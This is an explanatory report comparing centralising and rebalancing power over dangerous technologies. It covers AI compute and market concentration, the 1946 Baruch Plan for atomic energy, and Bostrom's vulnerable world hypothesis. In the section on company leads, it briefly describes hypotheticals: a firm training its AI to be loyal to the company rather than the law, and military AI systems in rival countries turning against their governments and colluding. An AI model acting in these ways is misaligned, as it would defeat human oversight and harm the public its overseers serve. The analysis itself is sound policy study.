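# Recentralising or rebalancing power in response to powerful technologies

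## How technology shifts power, and two ways to respond

New technologies change who can coerce, outspend or outproduce whom, and some concentrate power while others spread it. Bronze made good weapons but was scarce, so a small class of charioteers could arm itself and dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to equip whole infantry armies, and power spread out again. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine retell this history, taken from work by MacInnes and colleagues (2024), in The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and political power. Societies that see such a shift coming have two broad ways to respond.

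Recentralisation moves decisions about a technology into fewer hands, so that someone can supervise or block its development or use. For example, a law could give one agency the power to license every laboratory. Rebalancing keeps or creates several holders of power, and strengthens the weaker ones or limits the stronger ones, so that none can dominate the rest. Examples include breaking up a monopoly and funding a rival or watchdog that can challenge it.

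The distinction between recentralising and rebalancing power is a working one, not an established one. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) use "rebalancing power" to mean checks and balances among people, the state, enterprises and AI. Their use is broader than the one here because they count some AI systems as holders of power in their own right. The two responses are also not strict opposites, since a competition authority needs considerable central power before it can break anything up.

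### What exactly gets centralised

Arguments about centralising AI often conflate three things that can be centralised separately: development (who builds the systems), access (who may use them) and authority (who makes and enforces the rules).

Authority over AI can be centralised without centralising development. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, contrasts the European Union, where one AI Office and one set of rules cover every member state, with the United States, which has preferred separate rules for separate sectors. The European approach is much more centralised, but private companies do most of the building under both. Access can also spread while development stays with one company. If a developer publishes its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model, anyone with the hardware can run the model and change it. Under restricted access, the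 developer offers a model, or its most dangerous functions, only to users it has approved, so access stays concentrated along with development.

Schiff treats ownership of the central body as a separate dimension. A single dominant company and a single public agency are equally central, but voters can replace only the people who run the agency. Companies currently hold much of the authority over how fast to move and what to release. Sharma and Monalisa object to this in the *Indian Express* because the firms that judge whether a capability is too dangerous to release also gain from moving first.

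Schiff summarises the general trade-off, drawing on Cihon and colleagues (2020). A central regime can pool expertise, cut costs and coordinate. Several smaller ones break less easily, are harder for an interest group to capture and adapt better to local needs. Neither approach is clearly faster, because local bodies can update quickly, while a central one can push a reform through everywhere if it has the capacity. These trade-offs are hard to weigh without specifying which of the three things would be centralised.

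### Two dangers that pull in opposite directions

One danger is diffusion, in which a technology, or the means to make it, spreads to more actors, some of whom will be careless and a few malicious. How much this matters depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to do harm with the technology compared with preventing that harm. If one user in a million wants to cause a disaster, a million users may be tolerable when the defences are good, but when they are poor that one user is enough to cause it.

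The other danger is power concentration, where one actor or a few can impose decisions that others cannot resist or reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that, in the extreme case, nearly all global power could end up with one country, one company or even one person.

Restricting a capability to prevent misuse makes the few who keep it more powerful relative to everyone else, and sharing it widely to prevent that concentration increases the number of people who might misuse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that "neither pattern is automatically safe". It also usefully points out that concentration is not in itself a catastrophe, so anyone who fears it has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction (courts, elections, competitors) would fail. The three mechanisms below are attempts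 at that explanation, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

### How AI can strengthen a few organisations

**The cost of computing power.** Training and running an advanced model require specialised chips, fast memory, buildings, electricity, cooling and engineers, and firms must pay for much of this before they have any paying customers. This favours firms that can finance large projects internally or reserve scarce capacity years ahead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which more computing power makes better models, better models bring in customers, and revenue from those customers buys more computing power. Larger firms also benefit from economies of scale, since training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

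*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. University groups cannot match this, which makes them less able to compete with companies and to check their work, because researchers without such machines may be unable to reproduce or challenge what a company claims about its own system.

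It is less clear which organisations the cost strengthens. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though its data miss some chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier laboratories (companies that build models at or near the highest capability yet reached), own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. A laboratory can therefore look dominant to its customers while depending on another company for its hardware. The top laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, although Epoch AI thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years.

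**The loss of people who can refuse.** Rulers and owners have always needed other people's cooperation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need taxpayers, workers and soldiers. This dependence may constrain states more than elections do. Even a totalitarian government needs human police, who can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow it.

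AI could weaken this dependence in several ways at once. If AI systems produce most of the economy's output, tax revenue comes from the profits they generate rather than from wages, and the state has less reason to keep its people educated and productive. If AI runs surveillance and weapons, fewer officers can refuse orders, and a government may be able to predict protests and stop them before they have any effect. Drago and Laine extend the argument to companies, which currently pay skilled staff well because they can leave.

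The evidence here is mostly analogy. The closest case is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil rather than on its citizens' taxes. The Intelligence Curse notes that such states do worse than more diverse economies at raising ordinary people's living standards. But oil states differ from industrial democracies in many ways besides their revenue, and Drago and Laine grant that cultures and institutions are slow to change. The mechanism also depends on AI that replaces most human labour, which no country has yet. Still, the argument seems right about the direction of the pressure.

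This pressure acts on governments as much as on companies. A state that nationalised every frontier laboratory would remove one group that might come to dominate people, but it would also gain technology that could make it less dependent on its citizens. This is a problem for recentralisation, at least when the central body is a national government.

The top AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that a lead of a few months would matter far more once AI systems greatly accelerate AI research. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a measure of capability doubles every year. A three-month lead then makes the leader about 19% better than the runner-up. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lead amounts to three doublings and makes the leader eight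 times better, even though the runner-up is following the same path and is still three months behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that when growth is faster than exponential, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger over time.

Cotra expects police, auditors and armies to need AI to defend people against AI. She worries that if one company's system is far ahead of all the others, only that same system would be strong enough to check it. The company might sell it to the government while training it to be loyal to the company, or keep it in-house and use it to develop weapons.

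How likely this is depends on how sharply research accelerates, as Cotra says herself. Drago and Laine expect something slower, because they think robotics will delay the transformation of the physical world and some progress needs data that nobody can collect quickly and cheaply by digital means alone. They therefore doubt that the first company to automate its research would automatically get an enormous lead. The speed of acceleration is probably the biggest crux in the argument about concentration of power, since checks that took decades to build could fail in months if research accelerates quickly, whereas a slower pace lets rivals catch up and gives ordinary law time to act.

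One remedy would be to make sure that several companies always stand at the same level. Cotra doubts it, partly because nobody could engineer it precisely and partly because of race dynamics, the pressure on competitors to move faster and take less care because others may get there first. A tighter race leaves less slack for making the systems safe. She is more interested in two other rules:

- a company must offer for sale any model that it uses internally
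- a company must train its models to obey the law and not the company, with internal controls that make it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise

Both need a third party to verify compliance. The plan therefore leaves development where it is, disperses access and centralises some authority in the verifier. The rule on sales would also let any buyer get the strongest models, which brings back the danger of diffusion. Cotra's short essay does not address this risk. Whether the rule is worth it depends on how well defenders can use the models they buy.

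### How concentrated the market is now

Much of the best-known data on market share comes from investors in the companies concerned. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, surveyed 495 decision-makers at American businesses for Menlo Ventures, a venture-capital firm and an investor in Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic took 40% of what businesses spend on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% in total. Another venture-capital firm, a16z, which is an investor in OpenAI, polled 100 chief information officers at large companies and put OpenAI's share of business spending on models at about 56% (The Decoder, *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*).

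Each investor's survey ranked its own investment first. The two firms asked different people about somewhat different spending, and both may have counted honestly. Both found that a few sellers hold most of this market. The 88% figure has since appeared in policy arguments, including the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), where Hrant Kostanyan cites it in favour of publishing weights. He works for Reflection, which signed an open letter supporting the practice.

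Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives a different picture by scoring each layer of the industry on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The index is the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu puts the use of frontier models at only about 1,150 and cloud computing at 1,410. The scores are far higher further back in the supply chain. The advanced packaging that joins chips and memory scores 8,100, with the Taiwanese company TSMC holding about 90% of the market. The machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

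The low score for models is somewhat doubtful because it is based on traffic through OpenRouter, a platform popular with start-ups and independent developers, in which Menlo has also invested. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of that traffic in July 2026, but their share among the American businesses in Menlo's survey the year before was 1%. The squares of Menlo's three shares add up to at least 2,770, well above the agencies' threshold. Whether the market for models counts as highly concentrated therefore depends on which customers are counted. The scores for packaging and lithography are much harder to dispute, because buyers there have no alternative suppliers.

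Newer figures suggest that the leaders' positions are not secure. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of the businesses using its payment services paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. Over the month, SpaceXAI's share rose 2.2 percentage points and the average price of model input and output fell 21%. The data cover only Ramp's customers, who are mostly American, and The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that the index counts how many firms pay each provider, not how much they spend. Still, falling prices and a fast-growing third seller would be unexpected in a settled oligopoly.

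None of these shares measures the lead Cotra worries about. A company that kept its best model to itself and sold little could be further ahead than any customer survey would show.

### How many holders? A worked illustration

A simple arithmetic model can illustrate the tension between the two dangers. The model is this report's own, and its probabilities are invented.

Suppose *n* organisations hold a dangerous technology. Each causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, independently of the others, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with every holder added. Domination happens only if all *n* holders fail as checks. Each fails with probability *q*, again independently, so the chance is qⁿ, which falls with every holder added. (With a single holder, *q* is just the chance that its own restraint fails.) The combined risk is at most the sum:

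1 − (1 − p)ⁿ + qⁿ

It is "at most" because both disasters might happen, and the sum counts that case twice. The table sets *q* at 20% throughout.

| Holders | p = 1%, checks fail independently | p = 1%, checks all fail together | p = 30%, checks fail independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0% | 21.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 22.0% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 23.0% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 29.6% | 97.2% |

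With *p* at 1%, going from one holder to three cuts the bound from 21% to about 3.8%. A fourth holder would raise the bound, removing 0.6 percentage points of domination risk but adding about one point of catastrophe risk. With ten holders, the bound is 9.6%. With *p* at 30%, one holder is best. As long as both probabilities are below one half, two holders give a lower bound than one exactly when *p* is smaller than *q*, meaning that a typical holder is less likely to cause a disaster than a sole holder is to become a tyrant. People who disagree about centralising a technology often disagree about those two probabilities.

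The middle column drops the assumption that the checks fail independently, and nearly all the benefit of dividing power came from that assumption. If whatever defeats one check defeats them all, the risk of domination stays at 20% however many holders of power there are, and each new holder only adds another chance of catastrophe. Real cases lie between these two extremes. Kostanyan points to the American corn blight and the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, where one weakness affected a whole system because so much of it was alike. Rival AI companies buy chips that pass through the same packaging plants. Cotra raises the possibility that the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries, trained in broadly similar ways, might both turn against their governments and cooperate in doing so. Three laboratories that share a supplier, a training method and a regulator may amount to little more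 than one check.

The model also holds *p* fixed as *n* grows, but racing could make each holder less careful and so raise *p*. In the earlier example of three holders with independent checks, the three have a lower bound than a lone holder with a *p* of 1% only while each rival's *p* stays below about 7%.

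## The Baruch Plan of 1946: international ownership of atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States proposed that an international body should own or manage every dangerous stage of producing atomic energy. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs, and had dropped two on Japan the previous August. The plan would have moved development of the dangerous technology, access to it and authority over it to one organisation, so it is an unusually complete case of recentralisation.

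The idea of international ownership came from five consultants to the State Department, who set it out in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) after seven weeks of study and visits to the plants that had made the bomb. Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the supervising committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and the other three consultants were senior men from industry. The consultants started from three premises that the American, British and Canadian leaders had declared in November 1945: the bomb was more destructive than any earlier weapon, there was no adequate defence against it, and no country could keep a monopoly of it.

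### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants first considered banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. They rejected this scheme because peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps. A plant that enriches uranium for fuel can also enrich it for a bomb, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant would have to work out what its operators intended.

They cited an estimate that a single diffusion-type enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. Few able scientists would want such a job, which offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and they could not search sensibly for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of. Countries that suspected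 others of cheating would have a reason to cheat themselves.

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. If only an international body could mine uranium or run an enrichment plant, anyone else's mine or plant would be illegal whatever its purpose, and inspectors would only need to find it. Two physical facts made this plausible. Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so control could begin at the mine. Making a bomb from mined uranium also required so many large and unusual installations that the consultants thought nobody could hide a programme big enough to matter.

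### What the Authority would run

They called the new body the Atomic Development Authority and divided the field roughly as follows.

| Activity | Who would run it |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The Authority |
| Enriching uranium, making plutonium | The Authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority |
| Power reactors using denatured fuel | Countries or companies, under licence and supervision |
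| Small research reactors | Countries or companies, under licence with occasional visits |
| Radioactive tracers for medicine and science | Anyone |

Denatured fuel contains an added substance that must be removed before the fuel can be used in a bomb. The consultants estimated that a country would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one such power reactor into a small number of weapons. They wanted the Authority to hold only what security required, though they expected it would still generate about half of all atomic power as a by-product of making the fuel. It would do research on explosives so that it always knew at least as much as anyone trying to evade it. It could also change which work was classed as safe or dangerous as the science changed.

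The Authority would have no army able to defend its plants against the country they stood in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals would have similar ones on theirs. The plan recentralised ownership but rebalanced physical capability in case the Authority collapsed. However, a country with plants on its territory could also build a bomb sooner. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, estimated that a country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch but only 12 months after seizing a plant.

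The consultants left negotiators to decide when the United States would stop making bombs. They thought the order of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked once they had.

### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Baruch was a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' scheme, though he asked for "managerial control or ownership" where they had leaned towards ownership. His main addition was a demand for swift and certain penalties for five offences, ranging from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could normally veto such penalties, and Baruch wanted them to lose that power where it would protect a violator.

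Baruch also proposed a sequence that favoured America. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its full know-how only after countries had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations.

Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament before enforcement. According to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), he proposed a convention under which countries would renounce the use, production and possession of atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any at the time. A committee would work on policing and sanctions.

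The two sides moved closer on inspection. In July Gromyko told a UN committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated its importance, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*. By December he accepted that inspectors could take routine decisions by majority vote, but he would not give up the veto over punishment. On 30 December, after 82 meetings by Time's count, the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, called this a triumph for the American plan. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The US Energy Department's history, OSTI's *International Control*, judges that the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

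### Why it failed

The veto is probably the weakest explanation, though it got most of the attention at the time. As Kihss reported, the commission recognised in its text that a grave violation might give other countries a right of self-defence under the UN Charter, which does not require the Security Council's permission. The other powers could therefore fight a violator despite a veto if they were willing, and abolishing the veto would not have helped much if they were not.

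The dispute is better explained by distrust. The Soviet Union could count on one friendly vote in a commission of twelve. National Library of New Zealand papers record the later Soviet complaint that the Authority would really be an international trust, dominated by the United States through a voting majority it could always rely on. President Truman, in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, took the vote of ten to nothing as a tribute to the plan's fairness, but a Soviet diplomat could have cited it as proof that the United States had such a majority.

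The order of concessions made this worse, because each side asked the other to give up its main protection first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to surveyors and ruled out an independent Soviet programme while the United States still had its bombs. *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (Gromyko, 1946), sent to Moscow that December, records a version of Baruch's proposals that also let the commission decide when each stage was complete, so a body with a reliable American majority would have decided when American obligations fell due. Gromyko's convention would instead have had the Americans disarm before anyone had a working way to check for hidden programmes.

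A pause in bomb production might have been a useful signal. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the immediate cessation of bomb manufacture 1946* (2012) discusses an analysis by Richard Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, of whether to stop production immediately. But a history from Y-12, one of the uranium enrichment plants, describes the plant as running at full capacity during the talks.

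The American monopoly gave both governments reasons to hold back. American advisers knew it was temporary. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had overseen wartime research, expected the lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* gave a range of four to twenty. This gave Washington a reason to bargain the lead away while it lasted, but it also gave Moscow a reason to wait. Even after a complete handover, the Americans would still have had people who had built bombs, and the consultants themselves considered that experience a large part of the country's superiority. Meanwhile, the United States was demobilising its army and, according to OSTI, saw its bombs as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe.

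Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary by the historian David Holloway on Soviet cables, notes that Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. The cables show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, added international inspection to their position after the Americans attacked its absence. Holloway reads this as an effort to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly while offering a respectable alternative. He doubts that either man thought agreement possible or even desirable.

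Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either, so the remark also supports the monopoly explanation. This is late testimony from an interested party, but the date of the Soviet programme does not depend on it. Distrust and bad sequencing probably affected how the talks failed more than whether they failed. This is uncertain because the United States never offered to stop building bombs first, the one offer that would have tested it.

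### What came instead

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and Britain, France and China followed by 1964. The nuclear powers have since relied on deterrence, in which each refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate. Power ended up divided between rivals, much as it would be under a policy of rebalancing, although nobody had planned it.

Governments later revived central control in a narrower form, centralising inspection but leaving the plants under national control and letting a few countries keep their bombs. They founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. The other members promise not to build weapons and let IAEA inspectors check their nuclear material, a system known as safeguards. In return,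 the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. The consultants of 1946 had warned against relying on inspectors while national governments ran the plants.

In March 1963 President Kennedy spoke of a possible world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states. Today there are nine: the original five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built a few weapons and then dismantled them. This is evidence in favour of the non-proliferation regime, but it is weaker than it looks. Kennedy was not making a neutral forecast, but describing a danger he wanted to avert while he sought a ban on nuclear tests. Many countries that could have built a bomb also had other reasons not to, such as American protection, the expense or export controls on the equipment.

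Inspection alone has a more mixed record. Iraq hid a weapons programme from the IAEA until after the Gulf War of 1991, and North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The consultants were right that inspectors need other measures to support them, though those measures probably didn't have to include international ownership, as the consultants thought.

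The number of nuclear states is also a poor measure of the danger from existing weapons. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) judged that Baruch's prophecy, that failure would make everyone a slave to fear, had proved all too accurate. There have been several near-accidents. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which came close to exploding. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

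The absence of nuclear war since 1949 is some reassurance, but it does not by itself show that the annual risk is low enough. Nobody knows the true figure. If it had been 1% every year, the probability of avoiding nuclear war for the 77 years to 2026 would still have been 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. If the same risk continued for another 77 years, the probability of avoiding war over the full 154 years would be about 21%.

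### When a central body helps

Atomic energy is one case, and an extreme one. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) draws its lessons mainly from trade, climate, health and labour. It uses "centralisation" to mean putting the governance of an issue under a single umbrella body, which is milder than owning the technology.

Their first argument for centralisation is political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is strong enough that the drafters of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental governance has no equivalent central body, and the results can be contradictory. For example, the treaty protecting the ozone layer long encouraged the use of substitute chemicals that turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. Their second argument is efficient participation. Poorer countries and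 civil-society groups can afford to take part when there is one body to attend instead of several.

But they also warn that centralisation can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% cut in tariffs. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to get a 38% cut among 125 parties. Schiff, summarising their work, noted that central bodies can also be brittle. An ineffective one that survives may block better alternatives, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation".

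They also describe a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which an agreement can attract many members or impose strict duties but rarely does both. The atomic case fits this well. Baruch insisted on strict duties, and the Soviet Union, the country whose membership mattered most, did not accept them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was less strict, and nearly every country joined, partly because it let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

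These are selected examples, and they can't separate the effect of centralisation from the effect of having powerful backers. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that the WTO had express American support and may simply have institutionalised American power. The central body proposed in 1946 also had American support, but it failed because another major power did not support it.

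### How far AI resembles atomic energy

Cihon and colleagues expect talks on a central regime to be slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when expertise is very uneven between states or between states and private industry. They see both conditions in AI. The first also held in 1946, when only one country had the bomb. AI changes quickly, as atomic science did, so a supervisor without its own research would soon fall behind. The peaceful and military uses of AI also draw on much the same computing power and skills, and a similar overlap in atomic energy made simple inspection unworkable in 1946.

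The largest difference between atomic energy and AI is the raw material. The consultants could build their scheme on uranium because nothing in nature could replace it. AI's nearest equivalent is advanced computing hardware. Cihon and colleagues mention it as one thing a central body might govern, and several current treaty proposals start with it. Chips pass through a very narrow supply chain, but they are manufactured goods with many ordinary uses. Better algorithms can also get more out of the same chip, so a limit that is safe one year may not be safe the next.

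The line between safe and dangerous work is also harder to draw for AI. Cihon and colleagues note that AI has no settled definition and that some critics think it too varied to regulate as one thing. They find this unconvincing, since governments run energy and environment ministries despite similar problems of definition. That is a fair answer for a body that writes rules, but it is less help to one that must own every dangerous activity and leave the rest alone, because the same general-purpose model can be used for both harmless and harmful work.

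In 1946 the American government could offer to hand over its atomic plants because it owned them. Private companies build today's leading AI models, so a government would have to buy, seize or regulate them before it could make a similar offer. The models are also easy to copy. A thief with the design of an enrichment plant still had to find uranium and build the plant, but a thief with a model's weights needs only suitable hardware to run it. An AI authority could spread its facilities among countries to guard against seizure, as the consultants proposed for atomic plants, but the whole model could then be stolen from any site that held the weights.

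## Bostrom's case for global policing of dangerous technology

The Baruch Plan depended on atomic bombs being hard to make in secret. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, asks what would happen if anyone could make an equally destructive technology at home. He argues that general protection against dangerous technologies would require policing that can stop almost any individual before they act, and global governance that can stop any state. This would centralise more authority than Baruch proposed, because it would have to cover technologies nobody has invented yet.

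### The urn and the black ball

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far most have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck rather than careful policy.

Bostrom's main illustration, "easy nukes", supposes that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery could set one off. He could not have explained the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret, and others would have discovered it anyway. A government might have closed every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. In the optimistic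 version, after a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and enforced the ban with informants, raids and constant monitoring, while in the pessimistic version law and order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it holds that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

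- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

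"Devastation" here means killing at least 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. That is well short of extinction, but 15% is more than double the combined share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

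| Type | Example | Source of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | A few individuals, once mass destruction is easy |
| Type-2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states with strong incentives to attack |
| Type-2b | Worse global warming | Very many people, each doing slight damage |
| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning people who miss a hidden danger |

The danger of the easy-nukes type depends on both how easy the weapon is to make and how destructive it is. Bostrom imagines a world where a semi-skilled team of five would need a year to build one small atomic bomb. Most cities in that world would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

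In the "safe first strike" scenario, Cold War deterrence is weaker than it was in reality. Missile submarines made deterrence more reliable because an attacker could not expect to destroy them all at once. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have survived fairly well, and mutual fear could have caused a war neither government wanted.

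In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, temperatures rise by 15°C or 20°C instead of about 3°C. People with ordinary motives could contribute to this. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% of annual income might persuade half of humanity to do something collectively ruinous.

In the strangelets example, a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists consider the chance negligible, but expert calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

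### Four routes to stability

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks the first two can help but cannot provide general protection.

Stopping all invention would be unrealistic, and he would count the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, an approach he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because a slight saving on nuclear power would not make up for easier bombs. But this only buys time if attack remains easier than defence even when technology is fully mature. (Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, is more hopeful about defence.)

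Changing motives also does little against easy mass destruction. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would take one such person or thousands to devastate civilisation, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly across several orders of magnitude. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty covers four orders, halving would prevent devastation in about 7.5% of cases. Changing motives looks more useful when only a few states hold the weapon, since neighbours as friendly as Finland and Sweden would have little reason to strike first.

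This leaves policing and governance, which address different problems. Preventive policing would stop individuals from using an easily made weapon, but not governments from attacking each other. It might even make war worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on states that could tax and conscript their people effectively. Global governance would ban weapons that make a first strike safe and inspect for them, and if global warming were worse, it would force every state to cut emissions.

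Some threats need both preventive policing and global governance. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it did so to protect a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. Neither remedy offers much protection against a hidden danger that everyone has agreed to risk.

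### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what very thorough policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the name is deliberately Orwellian) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and send anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer or dispatch police or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts and can withhold names and faces until they are needed for an investigation. AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse.

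Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. That price is hypothetical, not an estimate of the current cost. For today's population of about 8.2 billion, the total would be about $1.15 trillion a year. He expects savings on crime to exceed the cost if the system works as intended.

Bostrom does not judge whether, overall, the world should build such a system. He claims to have found one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and says the strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known. His practical suggestions are much milder, such as background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and having a few closely monitored companies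 make DNA to order instead of selling the machines that make it.

A dangerous discovery might give only days or hours of warning, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which carries a risk even if nobody intends to fully activate the system.

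### Does the argument show that such authority is needed?

Bostrom's argument shows only that a global policing authority would be needed if a certain kind of black ball turned up. Even then, the conclusion is about a *general* ability to stabilise the world. Someone who thinks nearly all the danger comes from engineered pathogens could support very strict controls on biology without supporting cameras on everyone.

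Whether a global policing authority is worth its own risk depends partly on how likely a black ball is. Suppose the authority would halve the chance of devastation but add five percentage points to the chance of a lasting tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the authority is worth having only if the chance of devastation without it is above 10%. If tyranny is twice as bad, the threshold is 20%. This is the chance that remains after narrower measures are in place, so good laboratory controls weaken the case for global policing.

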